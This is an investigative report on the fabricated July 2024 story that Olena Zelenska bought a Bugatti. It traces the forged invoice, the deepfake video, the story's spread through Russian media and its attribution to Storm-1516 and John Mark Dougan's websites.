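# The fake story that Olena Zelenska bought a Bugatti, July 2024

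## What the story claimed and how it was released

On 1 July 2024 Vérité Cachée ("hidden truth"), an obscure French-language news website, ran an article claiming that Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had ordered a Bugatti sports car for €4.5 million while visiting France the month before. The story was false, and the evidence for it was a forged invoice and a deepfake, a video in which AI has generated or altered a person's face or voice. Russian state media repeated the story the same day, and posts about it on X drew millions of views. The French government later listed it among the operations of a Russian influence campaign known as Storm-1516.

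### The claim and the evidence offered for it

The Zelenskys really were in France in early June, for the 80th anniversary of the D-Day landings. *No, Ukraine's first lady didn't buy a $4 million luxury sports car* (Cercone, 2024) notes that the president also met Joe Biden and Emmanuel Macron in Paris to ask for continued support. The car, the Tourbillon, is also real. It is a new Bugatti model that costs more than $4 million and reaches its first buyers in 2026.

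In the false story on smotrim.ru, a platform of the Russian state broadcaster VGTRK, staff at the Paris showroom showed Zelenska the Bugatti Tourbillon two weeks before its official presentation, and she became the first owner of one of only 250 cars. The Insider's *Russian propaganda fabricates French publication to falsely accuse Ukrainian First Lady* quotes this version at length. Other versions differ slightly. In the summary by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, both Zelenskys attended the private showing, while DW's *Fact check* (2024) mentions versions with one car or two.

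Vérité Cachée put the story under the headline "Olena Zelenska has become the first owner of the brand new Bugatti Turbillon", with the model's name misspelled. Above the text, as The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Russian disinformation networks ramp up attacks on European elections* (2024) describes it, stood a picture of Zelenska with her arm around Macron's wife, spliced with one of a sports car. Two exhibits came with the article:

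- An invoice from "Bugatti Paris" to "Mrs Olena Zelenska" for a pre-ordered Tourbillon. It bears the date 7 June 2024, a base price of 3.91 million and a total of about 4.5 million. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, also noted a "production date" of January 2026.
- A video of a young man introduced as Jacques Bertin, an employee of the dealership. Speaking French, he declares his support for Ukraine and welcomes the Zelenskys to the "Bugatti family".

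According to Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, a government body under the National Security and Defense Council, the invoice appeared on the salesman's Instagram profile. This gave readers an explanation for how a customer's bill had reached the press, since an indiscreet employee appeared to have posted it.

Claims about where the money came from were prominent on social media but absent from the smotrim.ru text that The Insider quotes. Malashenko (2024), in *Fact Check*, reproduces an X post of 1 July claiming that Zelenska bought the car "with American taxpayer dollars". An Instagram post from the same day, which Cercone checked, thanked American taxpayers over a photo of the invoice. The posts that Full Fact collected described the money as "aid money" or attributed it to British taxpayers.

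### Earlier stories of the same kind

The Bugatti story was one of many spread by Storm-1516, Microsoft's name for a Russian influence operation active since at least August 2023. Its operators invent scandals and have staged or AI-made witnesses reveal them. Microsoft has called it Neva Flood since March 2025. VIGINUM, the French government agency that detects foreign digital interference, analysed 77 Storm-1516 operations in a report that its parent body, the SGDSN, published in May 2025. The Bugatti story is number 42. In fourteen of the 77, the operators claimed that Zelensky or people close to him had diverted Western aid to spend lavishly or to buy property abroad. The supposed purchases included two yachts for $75 million and a casino in Cyprus. The casino story came out a month before the Bugatti story.

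Storm-1516's stories appear on a network of fake news sites, including Vérité Cachée, that the cybersecurity company Recorded Future named CopyCop. The sites mostly publish real news articles rewritten by AI, with an occasional fabrication among them. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* calls the network "likely Russian government-aligned" and counts 120 new sites registered between 10 and 12 May 2024.

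Investigators link these sites to John Mark Dougan, a former US Marine and Florida police officer who fled to Moscow in 2016 after the FBI searched his home. He has denied involvement with them and told the BBC he knew nothing about the Bugatti story (*A Bugatti, a first lady and the fake stories aimed at Americans*, 2024).

### Narrative laundering

Researchers describe the way such stories travel as narrative laundering. Linvill and Warren (2023), in *Infektion's Evolution*, define it as a process whose goal is to conceal the origins and sourcing of false or misleading information. The comparison is with money laundering, and they take over its three stages:

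- **Placement** is the first posting of the false information.
- **Layering** is its spread from that starting point to more credible sources. Each repetition adds some credibility and puts another step between the reader and the origin.
- **Integration** comes when more credible and genuine sources endorse the story and real users pass it on widely.

Their historical example is the Soviet campaign to persuade the world that the United States had created the AIDS virus. In 1983 the KGB planted a letter, supposedly by a respected American scientist, in an Indian newspaper that it had set up years earlier. The KGB could then cite the newspaper in later efforts. The main change since then is that creating a plausible newspaper, which once took years, can take days with web templates and AI-written articles.

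Some earlier writers used "narrative laundering" for stories that drift into mainstream discourse without anyone directing them. Linvill and Warren use it for a process that somebody organises, so calling the Bugatti story laundered in their sense is a claim about intent. The order of events can support that claim without identifying who was responsible.

### Placement: the website and the salesman

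Cercone's source list includes a *Wired* article about the Tourbillon from 20 June. Unless the planners knew about the car in advance, they chose this model after the press began writing about it and had about eleven days to produce the article, the invoice and the video. Somebody registered the domain veritecachee.fr on 22 June, and the Internet Archive first captured the site on 25 June. The supposed sale date of 7 June fell during the Zelenskys' visit but about two weeks before the car's launch, so the story had to include a private showing.

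Accounts disagree about where the video first appeared. DW traces it to a since-deleted Instagram account in Bertin's name. The Ukrainian center also points to Instagram, saying the website took its material from a profile with only four posts, according to *Olena Zelenska falls victim to deepfake video claiming she bought a Bugatti* (Rai, 2024). The SGDSN report says the video was first released on X but gives no link. *Deepfake video targeting Zelensky's wife linked to Russian disinformation campaign* (Mezzofiore, CNN) says it first appeared on the website.

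The evidence best supports Instagram as the place where the clip first appeared. Myth Detector's *The claim that Olena Zelenska bought a Bugatti Tourbillon*, a Georgian fact check, also describes the Instagram account and its four posts, and the story requires the clip to start on a salesman's own profile. But none of these reports gives the date the clip was posted there, so an earlier copy on X remains possible. Darren Linvill told Mezzofiore that the campaign's videos usually start on YouTube and that this one apparently had not, which he considered a minor change.

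### Layering: from Vérité Cachée to RIA Novosti

The 1 July article made a clip from a nearly empty account look like a news report and gave other media a "French publication" to cite. RIA Novosti, the Russian state news agency, cited it within hours. Malashenko found that RIA Novosti's only source was Vérité Cachée.

According to VOA, RIA Novosti presented the supposed purchase as confirmation of a recent report to the US Congress by the Pentagon's inspector general, which dealt with corruption in Ukraine. The report was real and did call corruption a continuing challenge, but it also described significant progress against corruption, which RIA Novosti left out.

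Most of the Russian coverage appeared on 1 July. RIA Novosti's article is dated that day, and VOA reported that "hundreds" of Russian news agencies and papers ran the story on the same day. The Ukrainian center also published its denial that day. On 2 July RIA Novosti deleted its article and left a note that the news "has been cancelled". The Insider names Gazeta.ru, Lenta.ru, Argumenty i Fakty and Moskovsky Komsomolets among the outlets that ran the story. The Moscow broadcaster RTVI published it and soon took it down. Myth Detector also found it in Belarusian media and in pro-government Georgian outlets, including Imedi TV, which deleted its report.

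VOA also found the story on dozens of American websites that called themselves local news. Most of them quoted RIA Novosti, so readers saw a national news agency as the source, and the nine-day-old website behind the story became even harder to notice.

It is unclear whether RIA Novosti's editors took part knowingly. In an earlier case, Linvill and Warren thought it probable that some or many of the Russian reports were deliberate layering by a single actor. The deletion on 2 July doesn't show whether the editors knew the Bugatti story was fake. They could have deleted it because they realised they had been fooled, or because it was no longer useful once Bugatti had issued its denial.

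### Integration: influencers and a news portal

The story reached real users on X through accounts with large followings. Simeon Boikov, a pro-Russian activist in Australia who calls himself "Aussie Cossack", posted the Bertin video around the time the article came out. Jackson Hinkle, an American activist whom the BBC describes as pro-Russia and pro-Trump, shared the invoice in one of the most widely seen posts.

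VOA found thousands of anonymous and pro-Kremlin accounts posting nearly the same text in several languages. The text contrasted Zelenska's supposed purchase with the deaths of Ukrainians at the front and ended, "Decadence in the midst of devastation is unimaginable." Such similar wording across so many accounts suggests coordination, though people also copy and paste texts they like. In Linvill and Warren's scheme, these accounts still belong to the layering stage, because their purpose is to make a story look popular before real users take it up. The stages overlapped in this case, and most of the social media activity took place within two days.

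The clearest case of integration was on MSN, Microsoft's news portal. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that MSN had syndicated a Jordanian news outlet's article about the story. MSN readers had no reason to connect the story to a website registered in late June.

### Timing and supposed audiences

The story appeared close to three political events, each of which has been used to explain who its intended audience was. Macron had dissolved the French National Assembly on 9 June and called early elections for 30 June and 7 July, and the article appeared on the Monday between the two rounds. NATO's leaders were to meet in Washington from 9 July. The US presidential campaign was also under way, and American aid to Ukraine was a disputed issue in it.

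On 1 July, the day the story was published, Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation wrote that "Russian propagandists" had launched the fake before the summit to discredit Ukraine's leadership "in the international arena". Ukraine is a party to the war, and the Center's interpretation rests only on the story's subject and timing.

Clément Briens, an analyst at Recorded Future, told Mezzofiore that the story targeted political readers in Europe. He thought it aimed to erode support for Ukraine there and to weaken leaders who back it, such as Macron. The website's history supports this view. Vérité Cachée and a sister site, France en Colère ("angry France"), went online less than two weeks after Macron announced the snap election, and the sister site carried a fake offer of €100 to anyone who voted for his coalition. The French Foreign Ministry's *France strongly condemns Russian actors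 and their intermediaries* (2025) lists the election as a case of interference by Storm-1516.

The Bugatti story is less clearly linked to the election. The SGDSN report identifies the €100 offer as the operation against that vote and lists the Bugatti story separately. French-language attacks on Zelenska had also begun before the election was called. Recorded Future (2024) found that another CopyCop site, mediaalternatif.fr, was publishing material against her and the French government in late May.

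The BBC thought the story was aimed at American voters. Its reporters had spent more than six months on the network's websites and concluded that the operation as a whole had turned from undermining Ukraine's government towards the US election. They thought the Bugatti story touched on several of the network's usual themes, including American aid spending. Recorded Future's own research from June 2024 also found that CopyCop's AI-written articles had shifted to the US campaign, with far less on the war or French politics. Briens and the BBC disagree less than they seem to, because he was describing one French site and the BBC was describing dozens of mostly American-sounding ones.

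All three readings are inferences from content and dates, and none is based on a cited plan or instruction for this story. They also leave out the Russian public, which heard about the car from Russian state media on the first day. VIGINUM describes Storm-1516's main aim more broadly as discrediting the Ukrainian government, most likely so that Western countries suspend their aid. That would fit a story in which the buyer and the car stay the same while the money comes from American taxpayers in one post and British taxpayers in another. It is unclear whether the operators made those changes or users did, adapting the story for their own followers.

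## How the purchase was shown to be false

Rebuttals began on the day the article appeared, and by 4 July fact-checkers in the United States, Britain, Germany and Georgia had rejected the story. They could show that the evidence was fake by examining the invoice, the video and the website, but a forged invoice does not by itself rule out a real purchase. Only the supposed seller could tell them directly whether a sale had taken place.

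### The denials

Nicole Auger, head of marketing and communications at Bugatti Automobiles, wrote to VOA: "According to an internal check, Mrs. Zelenska is not a BUGATTI customer." She added that Bugatti does not normally disclose information about its customers but was making an exception because the report was false. Malashenko and Cercone received much the same email, as did Koronen (2024) for *Ukraine's first lady did not purchase a Bugatti with taxpayer money*. These fact-checks all quote the same denial, so their number does not make it stronger evidence. Bugatti's press release for the Tourbillon (2024) lists Auger as the press contact, so they had reached the company's real spokesperson.

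The second denial came from the Car Lovers Group, which owns the Paris dealership's operator, Autofficina Parigi. The group denied that the sale had taken place and that it had issued the invoice. Cercone dates the group's statement to 1 July, while Malashenko dates the Instagram version to 2 July. The group called the man in the video a "supposed salesman", and according to Koronen, Bugatti told the broadcaster France 24 that he was not its employee.

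The group also said that it had filed a criminal complaint for forgery, use of forgeries, identity theft and defamation. According to Mezzofiore, the group did not say whom the complaint was against. CBS News, in *Deepfake targets Ukraine's first lady*, reported that it was aimed at the people who forged the invoice and shared the video. Both reports may be right if the group did not know those people's names. No outcome appears to be public. Filing a complaint doesn't prove forgery, but a company that had really sold the car would have taken a considerable risk by reporting its own invoice to the authorities as a fake.

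The story was about an invoice in Zelenska's own name from this dealership, and the two businesses that would have had to make that sale both deny it. Neither published any records, and both have a commercial interest in protecting their customers' privacy. A search for her name might also miss a car bought through a company or a friend, but that would not be the purchase described in the story.

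Fact-checkers differed over how much they could conclude without the denials. Myth Detector first rated the claim "without evidence" because of the website's age and the flaws in the invoice. It changed the verdict to "disinformation" on 4 July, after Auger replied. Full Fact wrote that there was "no evidence this is true" and said it had rated the claim false for Facebook's fact-checking scheme because of the dealership's strong denial.

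Arguments about the Zelenskys' wealth are much less useful, because they don't show whether the Paris dealership sold this car. autoevolution, a car news site, pointed out that the president reported a family income of just over $90,000 for 2022, far too little for a Tourbillon. That doesn't rebut an accusation of stealing aid money, because someone who stole it is unlikely to declare it. DW, by contrast, noted that the Pandora Papers, a 2021 leak of documents about offshore finance, had linked Zelensky to an offshore company.

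### The invoice

The invoice is the easiest piece of evidence to check, because much of what is wrong with it is visible to any reader.

| Detail | On the invoice | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Address | "Neuily-sur-Seine", twice | The suburb is Neuilly-sur-Seine |
| Currency | None | Bugatti prices the car in euros |
| Company details | No VAT number or trade register number | The dealership said that mandatory legal details were missing |
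| Bank details | A "BSB" number | BSB codes identify Australian bank branches; a French account has an IBAN |
| Language | British English | The seller is French |
| Base price | 3,910,000 | Bugatti's starting price is €3.8 million before tax |
| Production date | January 2026 | Bugatti planned the first deliveries for 2026 |
| Options and layout | A priced list of options under the dealer's branding | The dealership called the options inaccurate and inconsistent and the graphics outdated |

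The errors hardest to explain in a genuine invoice are the dealership's town being misspelled twice, the missing currency on a bill for 4.5 million and the Australian bank code. Frederick Davis, a law lecturer at Columbia University who specialises in financial crime in France, pointed out the code to Malashenko. A dropped letter or a missing detail is weaker evidence, because typists make mistakes and a bill for a pre-order might be less complete than a final one. The criticisms of the options and the graphics depend on the dealership's word, since outsiders would need a genuine invoice to check them.

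The wrong price is weaker evidence than it appears, because Bugatti's €3.8 million is a starting price and a dealer could charge €110,000 more. The Insider considered whether the wrong price might be in another currency and found none that would explain the difference.

Tax is a bigger problem. If 3.91 million is the price before tax, French VAT at 20% would bring the car alone to 4.69 million, more than the invoice's total with options. If the figure already includes VAT, the price before tax is about 3.26 million, more than half a million below Bugatti's minimum. Neither fits an ordinary sale in France. The numbers could fit a tax-free export to Ukraine, so they don't prove forgery, but a genuine invoice would have shown how the dealership treated the tax.

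The production date matches Bugatti's schedule, but this doesn't support the invoice, because Bugatti had published the schedule when it launched the car. The dealer's name was also easy to find. The salesman claimed to work for Groupe Schumacher, which Bugatti named as its Paris partner when it announced its new showroom there (2020). Malashenko notes that the business is now called the Car Lovers Group, although it still uses the Schumacher name for its sports label. The older name and outdated graphics would both fit a forger using old material from the internet.

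The SGDSN report concludes that the invoice's many inconsistencies confirm that it was forged. The report classes it as a montage, an edited or assembled image, rather than a deepfake, and suggests that Storm-1516's operators may base such documents on photos of real ones found online. If they used an Australian invoice as a template, that would explain both the bank code and the British English, but this is a guess.

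### The video

DW found no images or mentions of the supposed salesman, Jacques Bertin, outside this story, and The Insider found nothing connecting his name with Bugatti except the claim about Zelenska. Many real people are hard to find online, so this alone proves little. It matters more that his supposed employer disowned him, because even if the man on screen were real, he would not be the salesman he claimed to be.

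Most of those who examined the video thought it was made with AI. CBS News reached that conclusion because the man rarely blinks, does not move his neck and hardly moves his head. Briens, the Recorded Future analyst, pointed to cuts in the recording, a strange accent and odd lip and mouth movements. According to The Independent, he also noticed that the head moves while the torso stays almost still. Koronen also saw a mismatch between head and body, and an unnatural movement on the man's sleeve at 1:04.

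These signs support one another, but each has other possible explanations. A nervous person reading from a script may sit stiffly and blink less than usual, and an editor can cut a genuine recording. DW found the man's gestures and tone unsuited to his news but acknowledged that such impressions could be subjective. The accent may show only that the speaker was not French. The SGDSN report describes strong Eastern European accents in most of Storm-1516's French and English videos with human actors.

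Technical analysis gives better evidence that the video was fake. Clarity, a deepfake detection company, examined it for CNN and reported "a high certainty for AI manipulations, mostly around the middle of the face area". Malashenko ran the video through three detection tools, Hive Moderation, TrueMedia and DeepFake-O-Meter, and all three indicated that it was not authentic. Such tools can be wrong, particularly with compressed copies from social media, but their results agree with Clarity's analysis and with what several people had noticed by eye.

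Others were more cautious. The BBC's fact-checking team, BBC Verify, called the video "oddly edited" and wrote that it "may have been artificially created". It relied on Bugatti's denial and experts' comments about the invoice to show that the story was false. DW thought the speaker was "likely" a composite made with AI, and it seems fair to call this "very likely" on the available evidence.

Nobody has established how the video was made. Its makers could have animated a still photograph, using software to produce all the movement. They could also have filmed a real person and replaced the face, or changed only the mouth to match new speech. Clarity's finding is consistent with all three methods, because each can leave traces in the middle of the face.

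Some evidence suggests that the video was made by animating a photograph. Fakenews.pl's *Olena Zelenska did not buy a Bugatti car for 4.5 million euros* (2024), a Polish fact check, shows a comparison by osint_random, an X account that had called the story false on 1 July. It places the man's fringe in the video beside a still photo from the deleted Instagram account, and the hair looks exactly the same in both. Hair normally shifts between a photo and a later recording, and someone using a face swap would usually keep their own hair. A torso that barely moves would also fit an animated photo.

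The Insider found a possible source for the face. Online face-search services matched it to a picture in the Shutterstock photo library titled "Young happy man. Isolated over white background", with a score of 86%. The score measures how alike the two faces look, not the probability that they belong to the same man. If the match is correct, somebody took a model's face and gave it a false name and job.

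StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking project, described the Bugatti video as similar to a later fake interview, in which it found a stock-photo face laid over another person's expressions. The comparison suggests that the Bugatti video was made the same way, but the evidence comes from the later video. The origin of the voice is also uncertain. The Insider thought the exaggerated pronunciation of "Bertin" suggested a non-native speaker, which would mean a person recorded the words, but synthetic voices can also have odd accents.

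According to the SGDSN report, Storm-1516 appears to have used tools for generating voices or images since at least February 2024. With these tools it could show the faces of its supposed whistleblowers, whereas many of its earlier actors had hidden theirs.

### The website and the use of AI

Vérité Cachée had been online for little more than a week when it published the story, which would have been a major scoop. Malashenko found no contact details or information about who ran the site. DW found no authors' names, and none of the articles had a publication date. The site's title lacked the accents that French spelling requires, and the headline misspelled "Tourbillon", an ordinary French word. These are good reasons to distrust a website, though a new and careless one could still publish a true story. The missing accents are the weakest of these reasons, since web addresses and logos often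 omit them.

DW noticed that nearly every headline on the site's other articles began "Voici un titre court pour l'article" ("Here is a short title for the article"). This looks like the opening of a chatbot's reply, which a person or an automated program had published along with the title.

An article about Russian forces shooting down a drone began with another kind of leftover text, a paragraph stating that "Republicans, Trump, DeSantis and Russia are good", listing Democrats, Biden and the war in Ukraine among the things that are bad, and inviting the reader to add more information if necessary. Fakenews.pl found the same paragraph in several of the site's articles. The Insider took it for instructions from the writers' superiors, while Fakenews.pl thought it could be either guidance for human writers or a prompt for an AI system. A prompt is more likely, because the BBC found similar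 instructions on other sites in the network, including "Please rewrite this article taking a conservative stance", and the chatbot-style headlines show that Vérité Cachée was using the same kind of software.

Sources disagree on whether AI wrote the Bugatti article. Cercone found the leftover AI instructions in other articles on the site. The Insider ran the site's texts through the detectors CudekAI, Copyleaks and QuillBot, which identified the others as AI-generated but not the one about Zelenska. It concluded that a person had written that article, and judged the writer not very literate because the car's name was misspelled. DW, however, thought the amount of detail made the text look AI-generated.

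The Insider's comparison is the better evidence, because the same tools gave different results for articles on the same site. But text detectors can mistake human writing for AI writing and vice versa, and a person may have edited an AI-written draft. The misspelling doesn't settle the question either, since a chatbot can copy a wrong name from its instructions. Ordinary image-editing software would have been enough to make the invoice, and AI isn't needed to explain any of the invoice's known flaws.

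The best-documented use of AI was therefore to fill the website with articles, though the salesman's face was very probably AI-generated too. Briens told Mezzofiore that having so many articles makes a planted fake harder to notice, because visitors who look around the site find older articles that usually pass a first check.

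## How the story was traced to John Mark Dougan's websites and Storm-1516

Attributing the story to the people behind it involved four claims: that it followed a known method, that its website belonged to a network linked to John Mark Dougan, that the story was part of Storm-1516, and that the Russian state supported the people responsible. The evidence is strongest for the claim about the website. There is also good evidence of state support, but it concerns the network as a whole and not the Bugatti story.

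### The Cartier story and the method

Nine months earlier, Zelenska had been the target of a very similar story. In a video, a woman who called herself a former intern at Cartier in New York claimed that Zelenska had spent $1.1 million there during her husband's visit to the United Nations, and had then got her dismissed. A receipt appeared on screen long enough for viewers to copy it. Linvill and Warren, both professors at Clemson University in South Carolina, reconstructed how the story spread in 2023:

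- On 30 September a YouTube account posted the video, its only post. The clip supposedly came from the intern's own Instagram account, which was set to private.
- On 2 October NetAfrique, a news site in Burkina Faso, reported the claim. Within hours at least four more African sites had versions of it. The Nation, in Nigeria, listed its article among "sponsored content", which suggests that somebody had paid for it.
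- On 3 October an anonymous X account, whose 306 followers were all empty profiles, began pushing The Nation's article in replies to right-leaning influencers. One of them posted the story the next day and drew nearly three quarters of a million views.
- On 4 and 5 October more than three dozen Russian news outlets ran it, citing The Nation.

On 7 October the Italian news site Open identified the "intern" as a student and salon manager living in St Petersburg.

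Linvill and Warren found only one outlet apparently aimed at American readers that carried the story, DC Weekly, which posed as a Washington newspaper. They traced the site to Dougan through its technical records. When it relaunched in April 2021, it shared an internet address with his personal website, two sites selling his books and a security firm called Falcon Eye Tech. An early registration record listed the owner as "Mark Dugan". DC Weekly and Falcon Eye Tech also used the same security certificate, and the first author account on both sites was named "Devlin". The byline on DC Weekly's Cartier article was Jessica Devlin, an invented journalist whose profile picture showed the real writer Judy Batalion. Any one of these matches might have an innocent explanation, but it is hard to think of one that explains them all.

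The Clemson report describes a method that the Bugatti story can be compared with, but it contains no evidence about the story itself because it came out in December 2023, more than six months earlier. Linvill told Mezzofiore in July 2024 that the Bugatti video and the website bore the hallmarks of the same campaign, apart from the missing YouTube video.

The two plots are also similar. In each, a shop employee says Zelenska made an extravagant purchase during an official trip, and a bill seems to support the claim. But Russian media cited a Nigerian newspaper in 2023 and Vérité Cachée in 2024, so the network's own site had replaced the paid newspaper as the source. This fits a wider change, as VIGINUM found that at least 18 of the 77 Storm-1516 stories it studied first appeared on CopyCop's websites or social media accounts, mostly from May 2024 onwards.

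Simeon Boikov's early post of the Bertin video also suggests a link to Storm-1516. Boikov has lived in the Russian consulate in Sydney since December 2022, and VIGINUM names him as one of a small group who repeated the great majority of Storm-1516's stories. In November 2024, the owner of an American-themed X account admitted that Boikov had paid him $100 to post a fake video about Haitians voting illegally. VIGINUM attributes that video to Storm-1516 as well.

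This evidence makes the people behind the Cartier story the obvious suspects, but it doesn't prove they did it. Anyone could have read the Clemson report and copied the method, and Boikov might have shared a stranger's video because he liked it.

### The website and the shared address

Technical records link the story more firmly to Dougan. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism and the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, compared the suspect domains' IP addresses, WHOIS registration records and the servers that connect each domain name to its website. On 6 July 2024 they reported that Vérité Cachée and its sister site, France en Colère, belonged to the network linked to Dougan. Recorded Future had placed Vérité Cachée in the same network. The BBC journalist Shayan Sardarizadeh had also publicly connected the story to Dougan's sites within days of its appearance,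 according to Motor1's *No, Volodomyr Zelensky's Wife Didn't Buy a Bugatti Tourbillion*.

The Bureau's article describes the types of records used but does not list the matches. VIGINUM later published one, which showed that veritecachee.fr had used the same IP address as falconeye.tech, the site of Dougan's security business, and bostontimes.com, one of the fake American newspapers. At least nine other sites linked to Dougan had also used that address.

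An IP address identifies an internet connection rather than a person, so its value as evidence depends on who else uses it. A commercial hosting company may put hundreds of customers' websites on one server, so two sites that share an address may be unrelated. Services such as Cloudflare, which relay traffic between a website and its visitors, also show their own addresses in place of the site's. The address that VIGINUM found is much more informative because it was one of only three that had hosted Dougan's older websites, and the other sites that VIGINUM names at that address were his business and fake news outlets. An unrelated French website would be very unlikely to share it by chance.

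The match is a little surprising, because VIGINUM also found that the network's operators had become more careful from January 2024. They used Cloudflare more and stopped repeating mistakes that researchers had exposed. Vérité Cachée, which dates from June 2024, may have been a lapse.

The evidence was less direct for the fake campaign site that offered voters €100. Its two addresses also had links to a known German-language CopyCop site and were numerically close to those of a fake casino website from the same network. Neighbouring addresses are weaker evidence than a shared one, since different customers can rent them from the same company. VIGINUM still attributed the site to CopyCop with high confidence, and Microsoft and Recorded Future reached the same conclusion.

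By March 2025 VIGINUM had connected at least 293 current and former sites to CopyCop through similarities in how their owners registered, configured and ran them. It says Dougan registered at least 84 of them on 10 May 2024.

Dougan told the Bureau that he was a "simple web host" and that several of the domains belonged to Mike Jones, a pro-Kremlin British commentator in Moscow. He sent a screenshot of a conversation, supposedly with Jones, about three sites aimed at British readers. When asked for Jones's contact details, he said he did not have them. The Bureau's own analysis suggested that Jones might have some link to those three sites. Dougan said he knew nothing more about the two French sites.

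The hosting explanation is partly plausible. VIGINUM found that Dougan had hosted websites for other pro-Russian commentators, including Jones, so a site on his server may be someone else's work. But at least seven CopyCop domains existed only to support one false story each. Somebody registered the casino's website in late May 2024, days before the casino story came out. Whoever registered it almost certainly knew the story was coming, which an ordinary web host would not have known.

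The shared address is therefore strong evidence that the people who ran Vérité Cachée had access to a server that Dougan used. It cannot show who wrote the Bugatti article, forged the invoice or made the video, because whoever did could have sent Dougan finished files.

### From CopyCop to Storm-1516

To attribute the Bugatti story to Storm-1516, investigators had to consider the method used as well as the website, because other Russian groups also publish on CopyCop sites. One of them, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, publishes some of its supposed investigations there. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, set up the foundation in 2021.

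VIGINUM's list of 77 operations includes both the Cartier story and the Bugatti story. The Bugatti entry gives only a title, a date and a place of first release, so readers have to infer why it was included from the report's general account of how Storm-1516 works. The story fits that account well, with its invented insider, its CopyCop website and its early promotion by Boikov.

Fourteen stories on the same list are about lavish spending, but this may support the attribution less than it appears to, because analysts may have grouped the stories together partly for their similar content. The technical link to Dougan's server does not depend on that grouping. VIGINUM also noticed that Adrien Bocquet, a former French soldier living in Russia, had released an earlier Storm-1516 video on a programme called "Vérités cachées" ("Hidden truths") a few months before somebody registered veritecachee.fr,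 though the phrase is common enough that this means little.

The attribution to Storm-1516 is fairly strong, but it leaves open who ordered the story and who did the work. VIGINUM uses such labels for a set of behaviours, tools and resources that one or more malicious actors employ.

### Evidence of Russian state involvement

When the Bugatti story appeared in July 2024, the evidence that the Russian state was involved was mostly circumstantial. The BBC reported that month that no hard evidence had emerged that the state ran these websites, and that it was unclear who funded them. It also reported that researchers found the websites broadly similar in scale and sophistication to earlier Kremlin-backed efforts. Briens told Mezzofiore that some Russian support or financing was likely, given the network's size and resources.

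More direct evidence came that October, when Catherine Belton reported in The Washington Post (2024) on more than 150 Russian documents obtained by a European intelligence service, most dating from March 2021 to August 2024. According to the documents, an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, began making payments into Dougan's Moscow bank account in April 2022. The two men often met Valery Korovin, head of the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow institute founded by the far-right ideologue Alexander Dugin. The officer appears in the documents only under a cover name, Yury Khoroshevsky, but two unnamed European security officials told the Post that he was Yury Khoroshenky of Unit 29155, which is responsible for sabotage and political interference abroad.

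In the documents, Dougan also boasts to Korovin about how widely the Cartier story had spread, which connects him to it far more directly than an IP address could. In spring 2024, when several of his sites ran into technical trouble, he pressed Korovin to fund a server that could generate AI content without Western services. It began operating that summer with the GRU's help. The Post gives no exact date, so it is unclear whether the server was running when Vérité Cachée published its article. The newspaper's account does not mention the Bugatti story.

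The leaked documents warrant some caution because the intelligence service gave them to the Post to demonstrate the extent of Russian interference through Dougan, and it could choose which ones to hand over. Dougan said they must be fabrications. Korovin called most of the claims "absurd and ridiculous", Dugin denied any affiliation with the GRU, and Khoroshenky did not respond.

VIGINUM could not confirm that Khoroshenky or his unit had a direct role in Storm-1516, but it found independent evidence about him. The programme of an October 2022 conference in Moscow, in which Dougan and Korovin took part, lists a Yury Khoroshyovsky as deputy director of Korovin's institute, the same post Khoroshenky holds in the leaked documents. VIGINUM then searched leaked personal data for his first name and patronymic with the surname Khoroshenky. It found a man who had given the address of GRU headquarters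 as his own, a detail journalists had previously used to identify members of the agency. These findings make the Post's account of who he was more credible, but they provide no evidence about payments or instructions.

On 31 December 2024 the United States sanctioned Korovin and his institute. According to the US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia*, the GRU gave the institute and a group of "U.S.-based facilitators" money to build an AI server, maintain at least 100 websites and help pay the rent on the apartment where the server was kept. The announcement concerns interference in the US election and does not mention Dougan or Storm-1516. It gives the government's conclusions without the underlying evidence.

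It is also unclear whether the Treasury's account is independent of the leak. The Treasury and the Post describe the GRU unit in almost identical words, as overseeing "sabotage, political interference operations and cyberwarfare targeting the West". Both may have relied on the same officials or files.

The European Union put Dougan on its sanctions list on 15 December 2025. In *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/2572* (2025), the Council of the European Union wrote that he is "publicly accused" of operating CopyCop and supporting Storm-1516, and that reports by Western authorities and investigators suggest he receives Russian support and direction. The Council concluded that he was "responsible for, implementing, supporting or benefitting from" Russian government actions or policies, which could describe someone who never took an order from that government. The decision shows that EU governments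 found the existing reports convincing, but it contains no new evidence.

Britain imposed sanctions on the institute and Dugin the same month. The UK government's *UK action against Russian foreign information warfare* says the institute coordinated support for Storm-1516, a connection the American announcement did not mention. The UK document also says that some of its analysis comes from open sources, so it may partly repeat what others had already published.

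The sanctions therefore add less evidence than one might expect from their number. The evidence that the GRU supported Dougan's network is still strong, mainly because the leaked documents are so specific and VIGINUM could check a few details around them. State involvement in the Bugatti story is an inference from that support, since none of these sources describes an order or a payment for it.

It is also unclear who directed Storm-1516 from day to day. In 2024 Microsoft considered it an offshoot of the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg "troll factory" that Prigozhin founded, and thought veterans of the agency might be running it. VIGINUM could not confirm all of this, but it found two cases, in October and December 2023, in which Storm-1516 promoted websites created by Prigozhin's old organisation, and it concluded that the two groups must have coordinated. Prigozhin's former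 staff, Dugin's institute and the GRU could all have been involved, and VIGINUM is unsure how the work was divided among them.

### Dougan's role and his denials

Dougan used websites against his enemies long before he moved to Russia. He worked for the sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, from 2005 to 2008 and later created PBSOTalk, a site for complaints about the office. The site soon carried smears against his former superiors. In 2016 he posted confidential data about thousands of police officers, federal agents and judges, which prompted an FBI search. In 2017, when he was already in Moscow, a Florida indictment charged him with 21 counts of extortion and wiretapping. Russia gave him asylum that year and citizenship in 2023. After the BBC first reported on his activities, a fake BBC website briefly appeared online, and VIGINUM lists bbc-uk.news among the domains he registered.

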